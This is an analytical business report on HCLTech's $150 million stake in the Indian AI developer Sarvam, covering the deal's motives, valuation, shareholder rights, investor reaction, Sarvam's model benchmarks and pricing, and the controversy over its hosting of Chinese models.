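In March, exchange4media's *Sarvam AI in discussions for $250M investment from Nvidia, Accel and HCLTech* (2026) put the round at $200–250 million. Outlook Business reported that Nvidia and Accel, a venture capital firm, were to lead it at that stage. By mid-May, HCLTech was to lead the round instead, according to a report by the news site Moneycontrol that Kumar (2026) relayed in *HCLTech Plans To Invest $150 Million In Sarvam AI*. The investment, round size and valuation in that report matched those the companies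 announced a month later. Outlook Business added that Bessemer would invest $50 million, and that Nvidia, Glade Brook, Activate and others would supply the remaining $100 million.

HCLTech's sum and its leading role were public 29 days before the order, so the company did not need the events of 12 June to decide on this investment. It could still have walked away, and the order may have made its board more comfortable with signing. The order certainly made it easier to interest journalists in the announcement, and several wrote about the two events together. HCLTech may also have already been worried about foreign control of AI, since the United States had been tightening its restrictions on AI chips for years.

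### HCLTech's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic

HCLTech has meanwhile tied itself more closely to American developers. HCLTech (2025) announced a "multi-year strategic collaboration" with OpenAI and called itself one of OpenAI's first strategic services partners. It offers clients OpenAI's products alongside its own AI services. It also agreed to give its employees ChatGPT Enterprise, the chatbot's version for large organisations, and access to OpenAI's models through programming interfaces (Deccan Herald's *HCLTech announces multi-year partnership with OpenAI* (2025)).

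The Anthropic agreement goes further. HCLTech (2026) announced it as a "Global Premier Partnership" less than four months after the US government had lifted its order. Gandharv (2026), in *HCLTech Sets Up Anthropic Business Unit*, gives the main terms:

- HCLTech sets up a business unit for Anthropic's products and a centre of expertise, whose engineers help clients try out Claude in secure test systems.
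- It builds products for particular industries on Claude and on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.
- HCLSoftware gets access to advanced models and can build Claude into some of its own products.
- HCLTech uses Claude in AI Force, its platform for IT support, repairing code and helping clients' employees with technical problems.

The Sarvam stake seems a weak hedge against losing access to these American models. If Anthropic had to withdraw Claude tomorrow, HCLTech would need another model to repair code in AI Force, and it would more likely turn to Google or to a strong open-weight model than to Sarvam. The Next Web judged in June that Sarvam was not close to matching Fable 5, and in November Sarvam was still planning its large model for coding and cybersecurity. The October agreement is still compatible with a hedging motive, because a company that relies more on Claude has more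 reason to insure itself.

HCLTech more plausibly regards Sarvam as one supplier among several, useful for Indian languages and small private models. This fits HCLTech's later partnership with Cohere and Vijayakumar's remark that the company has other options. Price may be part of the reason HCLTech bought shares in Sarvam but works with the others as an ordinary partner. At Anthropic's May valuation, $150 million would have bought less than 0.02% of the company. Sarvam was one of the few developers of large models in which HCLTech could afford a noticeable stake. If Sarvam does build a strong coding model, that stake will become a better hedge.

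### What a tenth of Sarvam would secure

A 10% stake offers little protection against the commercial dangers in the argument. Suppose Sarvam charges HCLTech $10 million more a year. Sarvam's pre-tax profit rises by the same amount, and HCLTech's share of that is about $1 million, so HCLTech is still $9 million worse off. If Sarvam instead wins a $10 million contract that HCLTech wanted and makes $3 million in profit, HCLTech's share is about $300,000. Whether HCLTech could stop Sarvam from doing either depends on the rights attached to its shares, but the founders hold many more shares.

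The effect on a supply crisis is harder to judge. Imagine that the US government again blocks the best American models, this time for six months, and that a bank in Mumbai uses one of them in a system that HCLTech runs. To keep the system going, HCLTech would need four things:

1. **A model that can do the work.** This depends on how good Sarvam's models are by then. HCLTech's money helps to pay for better ones, though so does everyone else's.
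2. **The right to use it.** HCLTech could get this from an ordinary contract, or from an open-weight licence.
3. **Computers to run it on.** Many other Indian companies would want Sarvam's computing power in the same week. A contract for reserved capacity would put HCLTech at the front of the queue, and shares alone would not. HCLTech's own planned data centres would be a better safeguard.
4. **People to move the system.** A new model needs fresh testing and perhaps a regulator's approval, as experts told Gupta. Sarvam's engineers could help, and they might well give their largest outside shareholder priority over other customers.

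The stake probably matters most for the fourth. HCLTech can prepare for the others through contracts and by designing systems that let it change the model without rebuilding everything else. *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, a note the technology research firm Gartner published after the order, recommends such designs and a fallback plan. If Washington also stopped chip sales to India, Sarvam could keep running its existing models but would have trouble training new ones.

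Open weights weaken the case for ownership further. Sarvam has released its 30B and 105B models openly, so TCS or Infosys can download the same files as HCLTech. HCLTech could also keep using its copies if Sarvam failed or a foreign company bought it. No government can remotely switch off a downloaded copy, which is why Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, responded to the order by recommending smaller and open-source models, including Chinese ones.

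Indian companies were already considering two Chinese open-weight model families, GLM and Qwen, when Gupta wrote in July. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of AI&Beyond, told her that such models were much cheaper to run on Indian computers and that companies could adapt them fully, but that the United States might treat their widespread use as a political signal. HCLTech has to take that risk seriously because it has American clients. Some banks and ministries may also refuse to use a Chinese model, so an Indian one has some value even if it is no better than the Chinese ones.

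A company that downloads Sarvam's current weights has no right to its next model. Sarvam says it will soon launch one with a trillion parameters, about ten times as many as its largest so far. It might not release those weights publicly, and HCLTech would then need Sarvam's permission to run the model on a client's premises. Being a large shareholder might help HCLTech get that permission early, but a licence agreed in advance would be more dependable.

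## The case against: a high price for a minority stake

If ordinary contracts could secure most of what HCLTech wants from Sarvam, $150 million looks like a lot to pay for the rest. Few people have said so publicly. On HCLTech's July earnings call, analysts pressed Vijayakumar about his plans for data centres, and the one who brought up Sarvam asked where else HCLTech could sell the startup's models.

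Krishnadevan (2026), in *India's Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam's Round*, wrote that more and more companies train foundation models but few make sustainable profits from them, so HCLTech's return is uncertain. Dutta, in *HCLTech bets just enough on India's sovereign AI*, a column for Reuters Breakingviews, called Sarvam "not a neat fit" because its models specialise in Indian languages and India provided only 3% of HCLTech's sales in FY26. She still thought the investment shrewd, because it was small enough to limit the risk and "showy enough" to answer critics who say that Indian IT companies invest too little in AI. A sceptic could take that to mean that HCLTech bought publicity. Kapoor, in *HCLTech Bets $150M on AI Startup Sarvam*, gives a second-hand account of a warning from the bank Morgan Stanley about the risks of a minority stake in such a young company.

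None of these critics worked out how well Sarvam would have to do to justify the price, but the companies' own figures allow a rough estimate.

### 315 times revenue

Sarvam's $1.5 billion valuation was about 315 times its FY26 revenue of $4.8 million. HCLTech's market value, which Dutta put at $32 billion, was only 2.2 times its revenue. But HCLTech is a mature company that grows by a few percent a year, so other young model developers make a fairer comparison. The figures below for Cohere, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral are approximate and come from press reports at the time and later company statements.

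| Company | Date of valuation | Valuation | Revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | June 2026 | $1.5 billion | $4.8 million in the previous financial year | about 315 |
| Cohere | July 2024 | $5.5 billion | about $35 million, annualised | about 157 |
| Anthropic | May 2023 | $4.1 billion | about $100 million, annualised, by the end of 2023 | about 41 |
| Mistral | December 2023 | $2 billion | almost none | not meaningful |

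Sarvam looks the most expensive of the three companies with a usable multiple, but the comparison is slightly unfair to it. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it exceeds the previous year's total when a company is growing fast. Anthropic's figure also includes growth after the investment. If Sarvam's monthly revenue in June was already twice its FY26 average, its multiple on the same basis as Cohere's would also be about 157.

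When HCLTech announced the deal, it said that Sarvam's daily conversations had doubled in two months and its calls from developers had tripled in three months. But as Krishnadevan points out, usage figures don't establish that customers will come back. A campaign to renew insurance policies, for example, can produce millions of conversations one month and none the next.

The thirtyfold growth in Sarvam's revenue from FY25 to FY26 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. FY25 revenue was only ₹1.50 crore (about $160,000), so a few contracts with large insurers could account for most of the increase. Another thirtyfold rise would take revenue to about $143 million in FY27, which nobody seems to expect. The absolute increase of ₹43.6 crore is a better indication of the company's size.

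Sarvam's FY25 revenue is also uncertain. *Sarvam AI*, in Inc42's company database, gives a figure of more than ₹29.1 crore, nineteen times the one in HCLTech's filing. On Inc42's figure, revenue grew by only about 55% in FY26. The most likely explanation for the gap is that Inc42 includes interest on the money Sarvam had raised from investors. At 7–8% a year, the $41 million from its 2023 round would have earned about ₹25 crore, which is most of the difference. If Inc42 does include interest, HCLTech's figure is the better measure of FY25 sales. But the filing's FY26 figure is unaudited, and the filing doesn't specify whether it excludes interest. If it includes interest, Sarvam's sales were below ₹45.10 crore and the multiple was even higher.

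The best argument for the price is probably that other investors accepted it, though some had other reasons to do so. Khosla and Peak XV already owned shares, and a high valuation makes their existing holdings look better. Nvidia sells Sarvam its chips. Bessemer had neither interest, so its decision to invest is stronger evidence for the price. Outlook Business relayed a report that Accel had considered the round and passed, but did not give the reason.

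Bessemer's decision is still an imperfect guide for HCLTech. A venture capital firm buys stakes in dozens of start-ups, expects many to fail, and relies on a few big successes to cover the losses. HCLTech had almost no other such stakes to make up for a loss on Sarvam. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) record just $1 million spent on equity instruments in each of FY25 and FY26, and the company put 150 times that annual amount into Sarvam.

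A high multiple can turn out to be cheap. Anthropic's valuation is now more than 200 times what it was in May 2023, but Anthropic is one of the most successful companies in the industry. Krutrim is a more sobering precedent. It reached a $1 billion valuation in early 2024 after raising $50 million, according to Whalesbook's *Sarvam AI Nears $250M Funding Round, Valued at $1.5B With Nvidia, HCLTech*, and later gave up building foundation models to sell cloud services.

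### What Sarvam would have to be worth

If HCLTech wants to earn 15% a year for five years, its $150 million investment must grow to about $302 million. If it still owns 10% of Sarvam by then, the whole company must be worth about $3.0 billion. But Sarvam will probably issue more shares to raise money, which will reduce HCLTech's percentage unless HCLTech buys some of them. If the stake falls to 8%, Sarvam must be worth about $3.8 billion.

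| Return wanted per year | Value of the stake after five years | Value of Sarvam if HCLTech owns 10% | Value of Sarvam if HCLTech owns 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $242 million | $2.4 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 15% | $302 million | $3.0 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 25% | $458 million | $4.6 billion | $5.7 billion |

A valuation of $3.8 billion isn't outlandish for an AI company in 2026, but by 2031 investors will expect Sarvam to have substantial sales. To keep that valuation at ten times revenue, Sarvam would need about $377 million a year, 79 times its FY26 revenue. Its revenue would have to multiply by 2.4 every year for five years. At a valuation of twenty times revenue, it would still have to more than double each year.

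This also assumes that Sarvam survives. If there is an even chance that the shares become worthless, a successful Sarvam would have to be worth about $7.5 billion for HCLTech to earn the same 15% on average.

Dilution could easily be worse than in the table, because developing models is so expensive. Sharma and Goel note that Sarvam must keep improving its models, and pay for the chips to train and run them, while customers compare them with better-funded closed models and free open ones. Krishnadevan called the $234 million a "drop in the ocean" by the standards of frontier AI. Five days before the deal, The Pioneer's *Silicon Valley is spending $700 billion on AI* described an Indian rival to the big American developers as an "arithmetic impossibility". That $700 billion is more than 2,000 times what Sarvam raised.

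Sarvam may not have to compete on that scale. The broker HDFC Sky described Sarvam's ambition as serving "a billion Indians" with small, efficient models, which would cost far less. But Sarvam also plans to spend the new money on frontier models, where it will compete with the richest developers in the world. If Sarvam pursues that plan seriously, it will need to raise much more.

Sorabh Bajaj told Sharma and Goel that failure might mean Sarvam can't afford frontier research and ends up building simple applications or offering consultancy on top of foreign models. For HCLTech this would be a poor result even if Sarvam's sales grew, because Sarvam would have become another services company. If Sarvam had revenue of $100 million and were valued at HCLTech's own multiple of 2.2 times revenue, it would be worth $220 million, and an 8% stake less than $18 million.

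HCLTech might accept a poor return on the shares if the partnership brought in enough other business. But at its June-quarter operating margin of 16.9%, HCLTech would need nearly $890 million of extra sales to earn back $150 million before tax. Business Standard's *HCLTech's next test* (2026) reports that AI services have higher margins than the rest of the company. At a margin of 25%, $600 million would be enough. Only sales that HCLTech would have missed without the stake count towards either total, and these sales may be few, since an ordinary partnership could have produced many of the same contracts.

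HCLTech could instead have used the $150 million to pay 500 AI engineers $100,000 a year for three years, and it would have owned everything they built. They would also have needed computers, and HCLTech might have struggled to find people who had already trained a large model. But such a team seems at least as useful as owning a tenth of Sarvam for adapting small open-weight models, the work that Vijayakumar emphasises most.

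### Rights that could make the stake worth more

A minority stake can be worth more than its share of the profits if the investor negotiates special rights. HCLTech has not disclosed any. Its filing doesn't mention a board seat, exclusive use of Sarvam's technology, a right of first refusal, preferential prices, an option to buy more shares or priority if Sarvam fails.

| Possible right | What it would be worth to HCLTech |
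|---|---|
| Board seat | Early knowledge of Sarvam's plans and finances, and a vote on its budget. The director would have to act in Sarvam's interest and would probably have to leave the room when the two companies were competing for a contract. |
| Exclusivity | Rivals such as TCS could not offer the same products. It would do little for the 30B and 105B models, which anyone can download, but could matter a lot for later closed ones. |
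| First refusal | If a rival offered to buy Sarvam, HCLTech could match the offer and keep its supplier. |
| Preferred pricing | A 20% discount on $10 million of yearly use would save $2 million a year. |
| Option to buy more shares | If HCLTech could buy another 10% for $150 million and Sarvam's value rose to $3 billion, the option would be worth about $150 million. A right to join later rounds at the new price would only prevent dilution. |
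| Liquidation preference | If a buyer paid $500 million for Sarvam, HCLTech could get its whole $150 million back. An ordinary 10% stake would bring in at most $50 million. |

HCLTech may have some of these rights. Investors usually set them out in a private shareholders' agreement, and none of the ten headings in the stock exchanges' disclosure form covers them. A board seat would be normal for a company that supplied half the round. Exclusivity is less likely. It would have impressed HCLTech's investors, but when Vijayakumar explained the advantages of the partnership in July, he mentioned only a closer relationship and stronger execution. Sarvam would also have given up a lot, because no other IT company could have sold its products.

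The liquidation preference is the most worrying omission because HCLTech may hold no preference shares, unlike the investors in August. In the table's example, not having such shares could cost HCLTech $100 million or more.

Without special rights, HCLTech has little power over Sarvam. Indian company law requires 75% of the votes cast for major decisions such as changing a company's articles. The founders can block such a decision with their 38.44%, but HCLTech would need the support of shareholders with about another 15%. Holders of a tenth of the voting capital can also demand a general meeting. HCLTech passed that threshold in June, but the August share issue cut its stake to 9.95%. Its share of the votes may differ slightly from its share of the company, so it could still hold the tenth it needs.

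HCLTech's next annual accounts may indicate whether it has a seat on Sarvam's board. HCLTech defines an associate as a company over which it has significant influence but not control. Under international accounting rules, a holding of less than 20% doesn't normally count as significant influence, but a board seat can change that. If HCLTech reports Sarvam as an associate for FY27, it probably has a seat or similar influence.

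Dutta suggested that HCLTech might get early access to Sarvam's technology, as Microsoft did when it invested in OpenAI. She also noted that Microsoft gained a huge customer for its cloud business. But HCLTech has nothing similar to sell to Sarvam until it builds its data centres, and OpenAI's models were much harder to replace than Sarvam's are.

### Whether HCLTech could afford it

HCLTech could easily afford the stake. On the July call, the company reported gross cash of $2.86 billion at the end of June, five days after paying for it. Net income for the quarter was $488 million, so the stake cost about four weeks' profit. It also cost less than a tenth of the $1.65 billion HCLTech paid in dividends in FY26. The investment came to ₹5.26 per HCLTech share, less than half the ₹12 dividend the board declared in July.

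The Sarvam stake looks bigger next to the money HCLTech normally keeps for investment. HCLTech made a profit of $1,878 million in FY26 and paid out $1,648 million, which left $230 million. The stake cost the equivalent of nearly two thirds of that, and about two thirds of the $227 million HCLTech spent on research and development that year. By this measure the investment was a serious commitment, and HCLTech's managers should have to show what it achieves.

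HCLTech pays out so much because its existing business needs little capital. It reported a return on invested capital of 40.7% over the twelve months to June. Sarvam is very unlikely to match that, but HCLTech couldn't have earned that return by putting another $150 million into its existing business. Its realistic alternatives were a bank deposit, an acquisition or a slightly larger dividend.

### How investors and brokers reacted

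HCLTech told the stock exchanges about the deal after trading ended on 15 June. The next day its shares rose 3.59% to ₹1,159.35, according to the investment adviser MoneyWorks4Me. *Sarvam AI and HCL Tech* (अंशु, 2026), a Hindi news report, presented the rise as the market's approval of the investment. The deal was probably part of the cause. The timing fits, and the Free Press Journal reported that HCLTech was up 3.42% in early trading while India's Sensex share index was up only 0.29%. About 4.4 million HCLTech shares were traded that day, compared with a 30-day average of 3.4 million (Bajaj Broking's *HCL Tech Gains 3% After ₹1,427 Cr Sarvam AI Investment*).

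But the value of the stake does not easily explain the size of the rise, which added about ₹10,900 crore to HCLTech's market value, more than seven times what the company paid Sarvam. Exchanging cash for shares worth the same amount would not have changed HCLTech's value. Investors must have expected a lot of new business from the partnership, or been buying partly for other reasons.

The shares had also been unusually cheap. They fell from about ₹1,148 on 9 June to ₹1,110 on 12 June, according to HDFC Sky, and had touched their lowest price in a year the day before. The rise on 16 June therefore did little more than reverse the previous week's fall. More than two thirds of the gain had gone by 19 June, when the price was ₹1,131.70, according to Trendlyne's *HCL Technologies Ltd*.

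Nomura, a Japanese broker, was the most enthusiastic. It repeated its advice to buy HCLTech shares and its target price of ₹1,600, which was 43% above the price before the announcement (Business Today's *HCL Tech share price* (2026)). NewsX reported that Nomura thought the deal could put HCLTech ahead in sovereign AI and speed up its work on multilingual products.

Several other brokers were negative about HCLTech, but there is little evidence that Sarvam was the reason. In July, JPMorgan, Jefferies and Citi had the equivalent of a "sell" rating on the shares. JPMorgan had just raised its price target from ₹1,000 to ₹1,060, while Jefferies had cut its target from ₹1,165 to ₹1,070 (Business Today's *HCL Tech share price targets by CLSA, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley, Citi, UBS* (2026)). In October, JPMorgan criticised HCLTech's slow growth, and Citi doubted that the company could sustain its profit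 margins. Both also thought the shares were expensive, and Citi calculated that they cost 20–25% more than TCS and Infosys shares, relative to earnings or a similar measure. HCLTech's shares had just risen by 8.28% in a day on good quarterly results, more than twice as much as after the Sarvam announcement.

The stake is too small to matter much to these brokers. A broker that considered it worthless would cut its target price for HCLTech's shares by only about ₹5. By comparison, Nomura cut its target by more than ₹270 between June and October, before raising it to ₹1,330 in October.

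## Are Sarvam's models good enough for HCLTech's customers?

HCLTech can sell services around Sarvam's models only if clients prefer them to the many alternatives, and its shares are unlikely to gain much otherwise. The models seem well suited to phone calls and paperwork in Indian languages, and Sarvam sells its main language model very cheaply. But the models are weaker at difficult work, and HCLTech's clients in Europe and America have few reasons to prefer them.

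### How Sarvam built the models

*Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes how Sarvam trained both models in three stages. First, each model learned to predict the next token in text, using 16 trillion tokens for Sarvam 30B and 12 trillion for Sarvam 105B. The text included code, web pages, mathematics and a substantial amount of material in the ten most-spoken Indian languages. Sarvam generated some of the text artificially. Next, Sarvam trained the models on good answers to difficult prompts and on records of agents using software tools. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the models attempted problems and received higher scores for correct answers, working code or clear writing, and training made the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

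Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, which makes them cheaper to run. Most layers contain 128 small networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and activates only a few (six in the 30B model, according to NVIDIA). Sarvam 105B therefore uses only about 10.3 billion of its 105 billion parameters for each token, and Sarvam 30B uses about 2.4 billion.

A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for every parameter it uses. Sarvam 105B needs about 21 billion operations per token, while a conventional model of the same size, which uses every parameter, would need 210 billion. The same chip can therefore serve more users at once, so each answer costs less in hardware and electricity.

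The design doesn't save memory, because every expert has to be loaded in case the next token needs it. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, Sarvam 105B takes up about 210 gigabytes, more than two of Nvidia's H100 chips can hold. Sarvam's compressed version of its latest model stores most parameters in about four bits and takes up 65 gigabytes. It fits on a single Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 card, which a bank could install in its own server room. Sarvam 30B can run on a MacBook Pro.

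Sarvam also designed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, for Indian scripts. Many tokenisers cut an English word into one or two tokens but an Odia or Santali word into far more. If an answer in Odia takes 300 tokens instead of 600, it costs half as much and arrives in about half the time. In Sarvam's tests on H100 chips, its 30B model produced three to six times as much output per chip as one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and up to ten times as much in Indian languages.

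### Results on general tests

Sarvam compared the 105B model with three open-weight models of similar size: GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese developer Z.ai, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. The last row of the table comes from Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), an outside evaluation from April that combines several tests into one index.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
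|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench v6) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 |
| Simulated customer service (Tau2) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |
| Outside evaluation (Intelligence Index) | 18 | 23 | 33 | not given |

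By Sarvam's own figures, the 105B model was about as good as the other three, and the best at customer service. Artificial Analysis placed it well behind GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-OSS-120B. The two assessments differ partly because they used different tests. On a hard test of programming through a text terminal, Sarvam 105B completed 1.5% of the tasks and GLM-4.5-Air completed 20.5%.

Sarvam 105B also did badly on a test that penalises wrong answers. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and there is no penalty for declining to answer. Sarvam 105B scored −60, which is what a model would score if it answered every question and got 80% of them wrong. Artificial Analysis found that both Sarvam models seldom declined.

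This is probably the most worrying result for a bank, because making up a lending rule does more harm than passing the question to a clerk. The bank can reduce the risk by giving the model the relevant documents with each question, as HCLTech's hybrid architecture would, but its staff would still need to check the answers.

Artificial Analysis was more positive about multi-step tasks that use software tools. Sarvam 105B scored 25 on these, ahead of GLM-4.5-Air's 21, while using fewer parameters per token. The 30B model compared worse with its rivals, scoring 12 on the main index against 22 for a Qwen3 model of the same size and 30 for GLM-4.7-Flash. That matters because the 30B model would be the easiest for HCLTech to install on a client's own hardware.

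Sarvam's best evidence of general ability may be Sarvam 105B's score on the January 2026 paper of JEE Main, India's engineering entrance exam. The model got 70 of the 75 questions right at the first attempt, and it could not have memorised them because its training data ended in June 2025. But it handles only text, so Google's Gemini 3 Pro had to supply descriptions of the diagrams.

Sarvam's models were still not near the frontier. In Sarvam's own comparison with larger models, Sarvam 105B scored 45.0 for software repairs, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, released in May 2025, scored 66.6. Sarvam 105B was also behind the best open-weight models. LLM Stats' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B vs Sarvam-105B* (2026), an automated comparison, shows Alibaba's much larger model ahead on all nine tests for which both had results.

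### The November 2026 upgrade

On 22 November Sarvam released an upgraded model, Sarvam-105B-1711. Its average score on eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 to 73.9, according to Taiwan's Yam News in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 74.0 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 66.3. In *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, Kanchwala takes this comparison from an X user's post. According to Sarvam's documentation, the results come from internal tests, not trials in banks, call centres or government offices.

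The score for Indian languages rose even more, from 30.1 to 79.1. The low starting score is odd, because Sarvam had called the original model state of the art in Indian languages. The new test may be harder, since Sarvam had based that claim on head-to-head comparisons with other models. Either way, a client that was disappointed by the original model has good reason to try again.

No outside evaluation of the upgrade had appeared by late November. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* page had no score on the current version of its index, which uses different and harder tests. The April score of 18 is a poor guide to the new model.

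If Sarvam's results are right, it has caught up with one of Google's cheapest models. Sarvam puts its upgraded model in the "Flash-Lite class", a reference to Google's lightest range. Models like these can sort complaints, summarise calls and hold routine conversations, but they can't replace frontier models for long programming or research tasks. Sarvam hopes to get closer to frontier models with a planned trillion-parameter model, which it intends to sell at a fifth of its rivals' prices, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*.

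For the upgraded model, Sarvam charges ₹10 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and ₹25 (about $0.27) per million output tokens, which it generates. The company advertises this as less than a fifth of Google's price. Faisal (2026), in *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model*, reports that Sarvam used a blended price of ₹13.75 (about $0.15), the average for three input tokens and one output token. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* lists $0.30 for input and $2.50 for output, or $0.85 by the same formula. On output tokens alone, Google charges more than nine times as much as Sarvam.

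The low price may not last. Sarvam AI's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits* describes it as introductory and valid only until the end of 2026. Sarvam also charges for the tokens the model generates while reasoning, so the saving shrinks if the model uses more of them than its rivals do.

### Speech and documents in Indian languages

Sarvam's advantage is more likely to be in Indian languages than in general ability. To test the original models, the company translated 110 English prompts into 22 Indian languages, each written in both its native script and Latin letters, which many Indians use in messages. It then had Gemini 3 compare pairs of answers on fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons on average, and Sarvam 30B won 89%.

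Such a high figure is encouraging, but Sarvam designed the test and another AI model judged the results. Prompts translated from English may also differ from what people in India ask. Sarvam's claims about language support are also inconsistent. Its model cards mention 22 Indian languages, while its developer guide, *Sarvam-105B*, lists only the ten most spoken, plus English.

Speech requires separate models. DQIndia's *Sarvam AI launches audio model for 22 Indian languages* describes one that can process low-quality phone audio, tell speakers apart, and preserve details such as dates and sums of money. Sarvam trained it on 1,024 H100 chips in five days, which would have cost about $250,000 at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. A large competitor could easily spend as much, so any lasting advantage probably comes from Sarvam's recordings of Indian speech and its experience with real calls.

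Engineers usually compare speech models by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. This rate can mislead because it counts every error equally. Hearing "fifty thousand" instead of "fifteen thousand" adds only one wrong word, but it is a serious error for a bank. Independent error rates for Indian phone calls are hard to find, so HCLTech would have to test Sarvam and its rivals on each client's own recordings.

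Sarvam has reported a score of 84.3% on an English document test and created its own test for documents in Indian scripts. Customers had used the document service for more than 35 million pages when Sarvam cut the price from ₹1.50 to ₹0.50 a page, according to Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Slashes Vision API Pricing by 67%*. Even at the old price, 35 million pages would have brought in at most ₹5.25 crore, or about $560,000.

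Sarvam has published actual error rates for Prism, a model based on Sarvam 105B that chooses between fixed options and estimates how likely its choice is to be right. A company might use it to decide which department should handle a complaint. webindia123's *Sarvam launches AI decision model with 44-millisecond response time* (2026) reports these results from Sarvam's own tests:

| | Prism | Rivals |
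|---|---|---|
| Score on Sarvam's Indian-language test | 82.5 | Perplexity Decider v1.2: 75; Jev 1.14: 70.8 |
| Accuracy on a cybersecurity test | 89% | Clef: 84.5%; Jev 1.14: 78.6% |
| Errors in English when at least 90% confident | 2.2% | not given |
| Errors in Indian languages when at least 90% confident | 4.4% | not given |

Prism beats the rivals in the table, but even this Indian model makes twice as many errors in Indian languages as in English. If a client let it route 10,000 Indian-language complaints that it had classified with at least 90% confidence, about 440 would go to the wrong department. That error rate may be acceptable for complaints, which staff can forward to the right department, but probably not for loan decisions.

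### What a million calls or documents would cost

The low price of Sarvam 105B makes little difference to the cost of handling calls. Suppose a company transcribes a million five-minute calls a month with Sarvam's speech service, at ₹0.49 a minute, and uses a language model to summarize each transcript. For each call, the model reads 2,000 tokens, including its instructions, and writes 300.

The company also processes a million scanned pages a month. With Sarvam, it pays ₹0.50 a page to turn the scans into text. Sarvam 105B then extracts the important details from each page, using 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite can read images, so it does both steps at once. The example assumes a page also takes 1,000 input tokens with Gemini.

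| Monthly cost at published prices | Sarvam 105B | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Calls: transcription by Sarvam | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Calls: summaries | $290 | $1,350 |
| **Calls: total** | **$26,300** | **$27,300** |
| Pages: turning scans into text | $5,300 | included below |
| Pages: reading and extracting details | $190 | $1,050 |
| **Pages: total** | **$5,500** | **$1,050** |

Using Sarvam 105B for the summaries saves only about 4% of the cost of the calls, because nearly all the money goes on transcription. If an AI agent also spoke to the customers, Sarvam's cheapest voice would add about $42,000 to the total, assuming 2,000 characters of speech per call. Sarvam's income from phone calls therefore depends much more on its speech models than on the 105B model. The speech models also face competition, since Flash-Lite can process audio directly.

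For documents, Sarvam costs about five times as much as Google in this example, but it could still be the better choice if it is more accurate. Suppose a clerk costs ₹10 for every page that needs correcting. Each percentage point of errors then adds about $1,060 a month, so Sarvam would save money if it got at least five fewer pages wrong in every hundred than Google. That is unlikely for printed English invoices, which most models read well, but quite possible for handwritten account books in Marathi.

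### Chinese models on Sarvam's service

In July, Sarvam launched a service in India for running open-weight models. Token Factory followed in November and offered eight models through one programming interface. Six were Chinese, one was Google's Gemma and only one was Sarvam's own.

The choice of models caused an immediate backlash. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) described Sarvam as the poster child for India's effort to build AI for its own languages and cultures. Critics thought a company with government support for an Indian model should do research instead of hosting foreign models. Raghavan's "digital colony" speech in the same week made the backlash worse.

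*Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) accepts some criticism of Sarvam's decision to offer Chinese models, including concerns about data security and public money, but defends the decision as a practical way to pay for research. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* (Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan) argues that Sarvam should answer for what it does with public support, but puts more of the blame on a policy that picks a few companies without building an industry around them.

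Kumar replied that running other developers' models doesn't conflict with training new ones. He said many Indian companies need fast responses and have to keep their data in the country, and global providers can't always meet those needs. Token Factory runs on chips that Sarvam obtained privately, and Sarvam's subsidised access to government computing had ended in March. Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reported that the government agreed Sarvam had not misused its support.

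Kumar also said that the government had paid Sarvam nothing directly. It gave about 20 start-ups a 40% discount on computing and paid the subsidy to the companies that supplied the chips. Faisal puts Sarvam's subsidy at ₹98.68 crore, almost exactly 40% of the ₹246.72 crore that the government lists as its support for Sarvam. The larger figure is therefore probably the full price of the computing, and the subsidy was about twice Sarvam's FY26 revenue, not five times.

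A Chinese open-weight model that runs on computers in India doesn't need to send any data to its developer, so the data-security concern is weaker than it sounds. The model could still have hidden flaws or give politically biased answers.

Prices on the service give a rough idea of how Sarvam's model compares with others. The table uses Sarvam AI's price list, except for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which only Google sells.

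| Model | Developer | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam | ₹10 | ₹25 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Z.ai | ₹13.5 | ₹45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | ₹14 | ₹55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | ₹35 | ₹90 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google | about ₹28 | about ₹236 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | ₹126 | ₹390 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | ₹200 | ₹950 |

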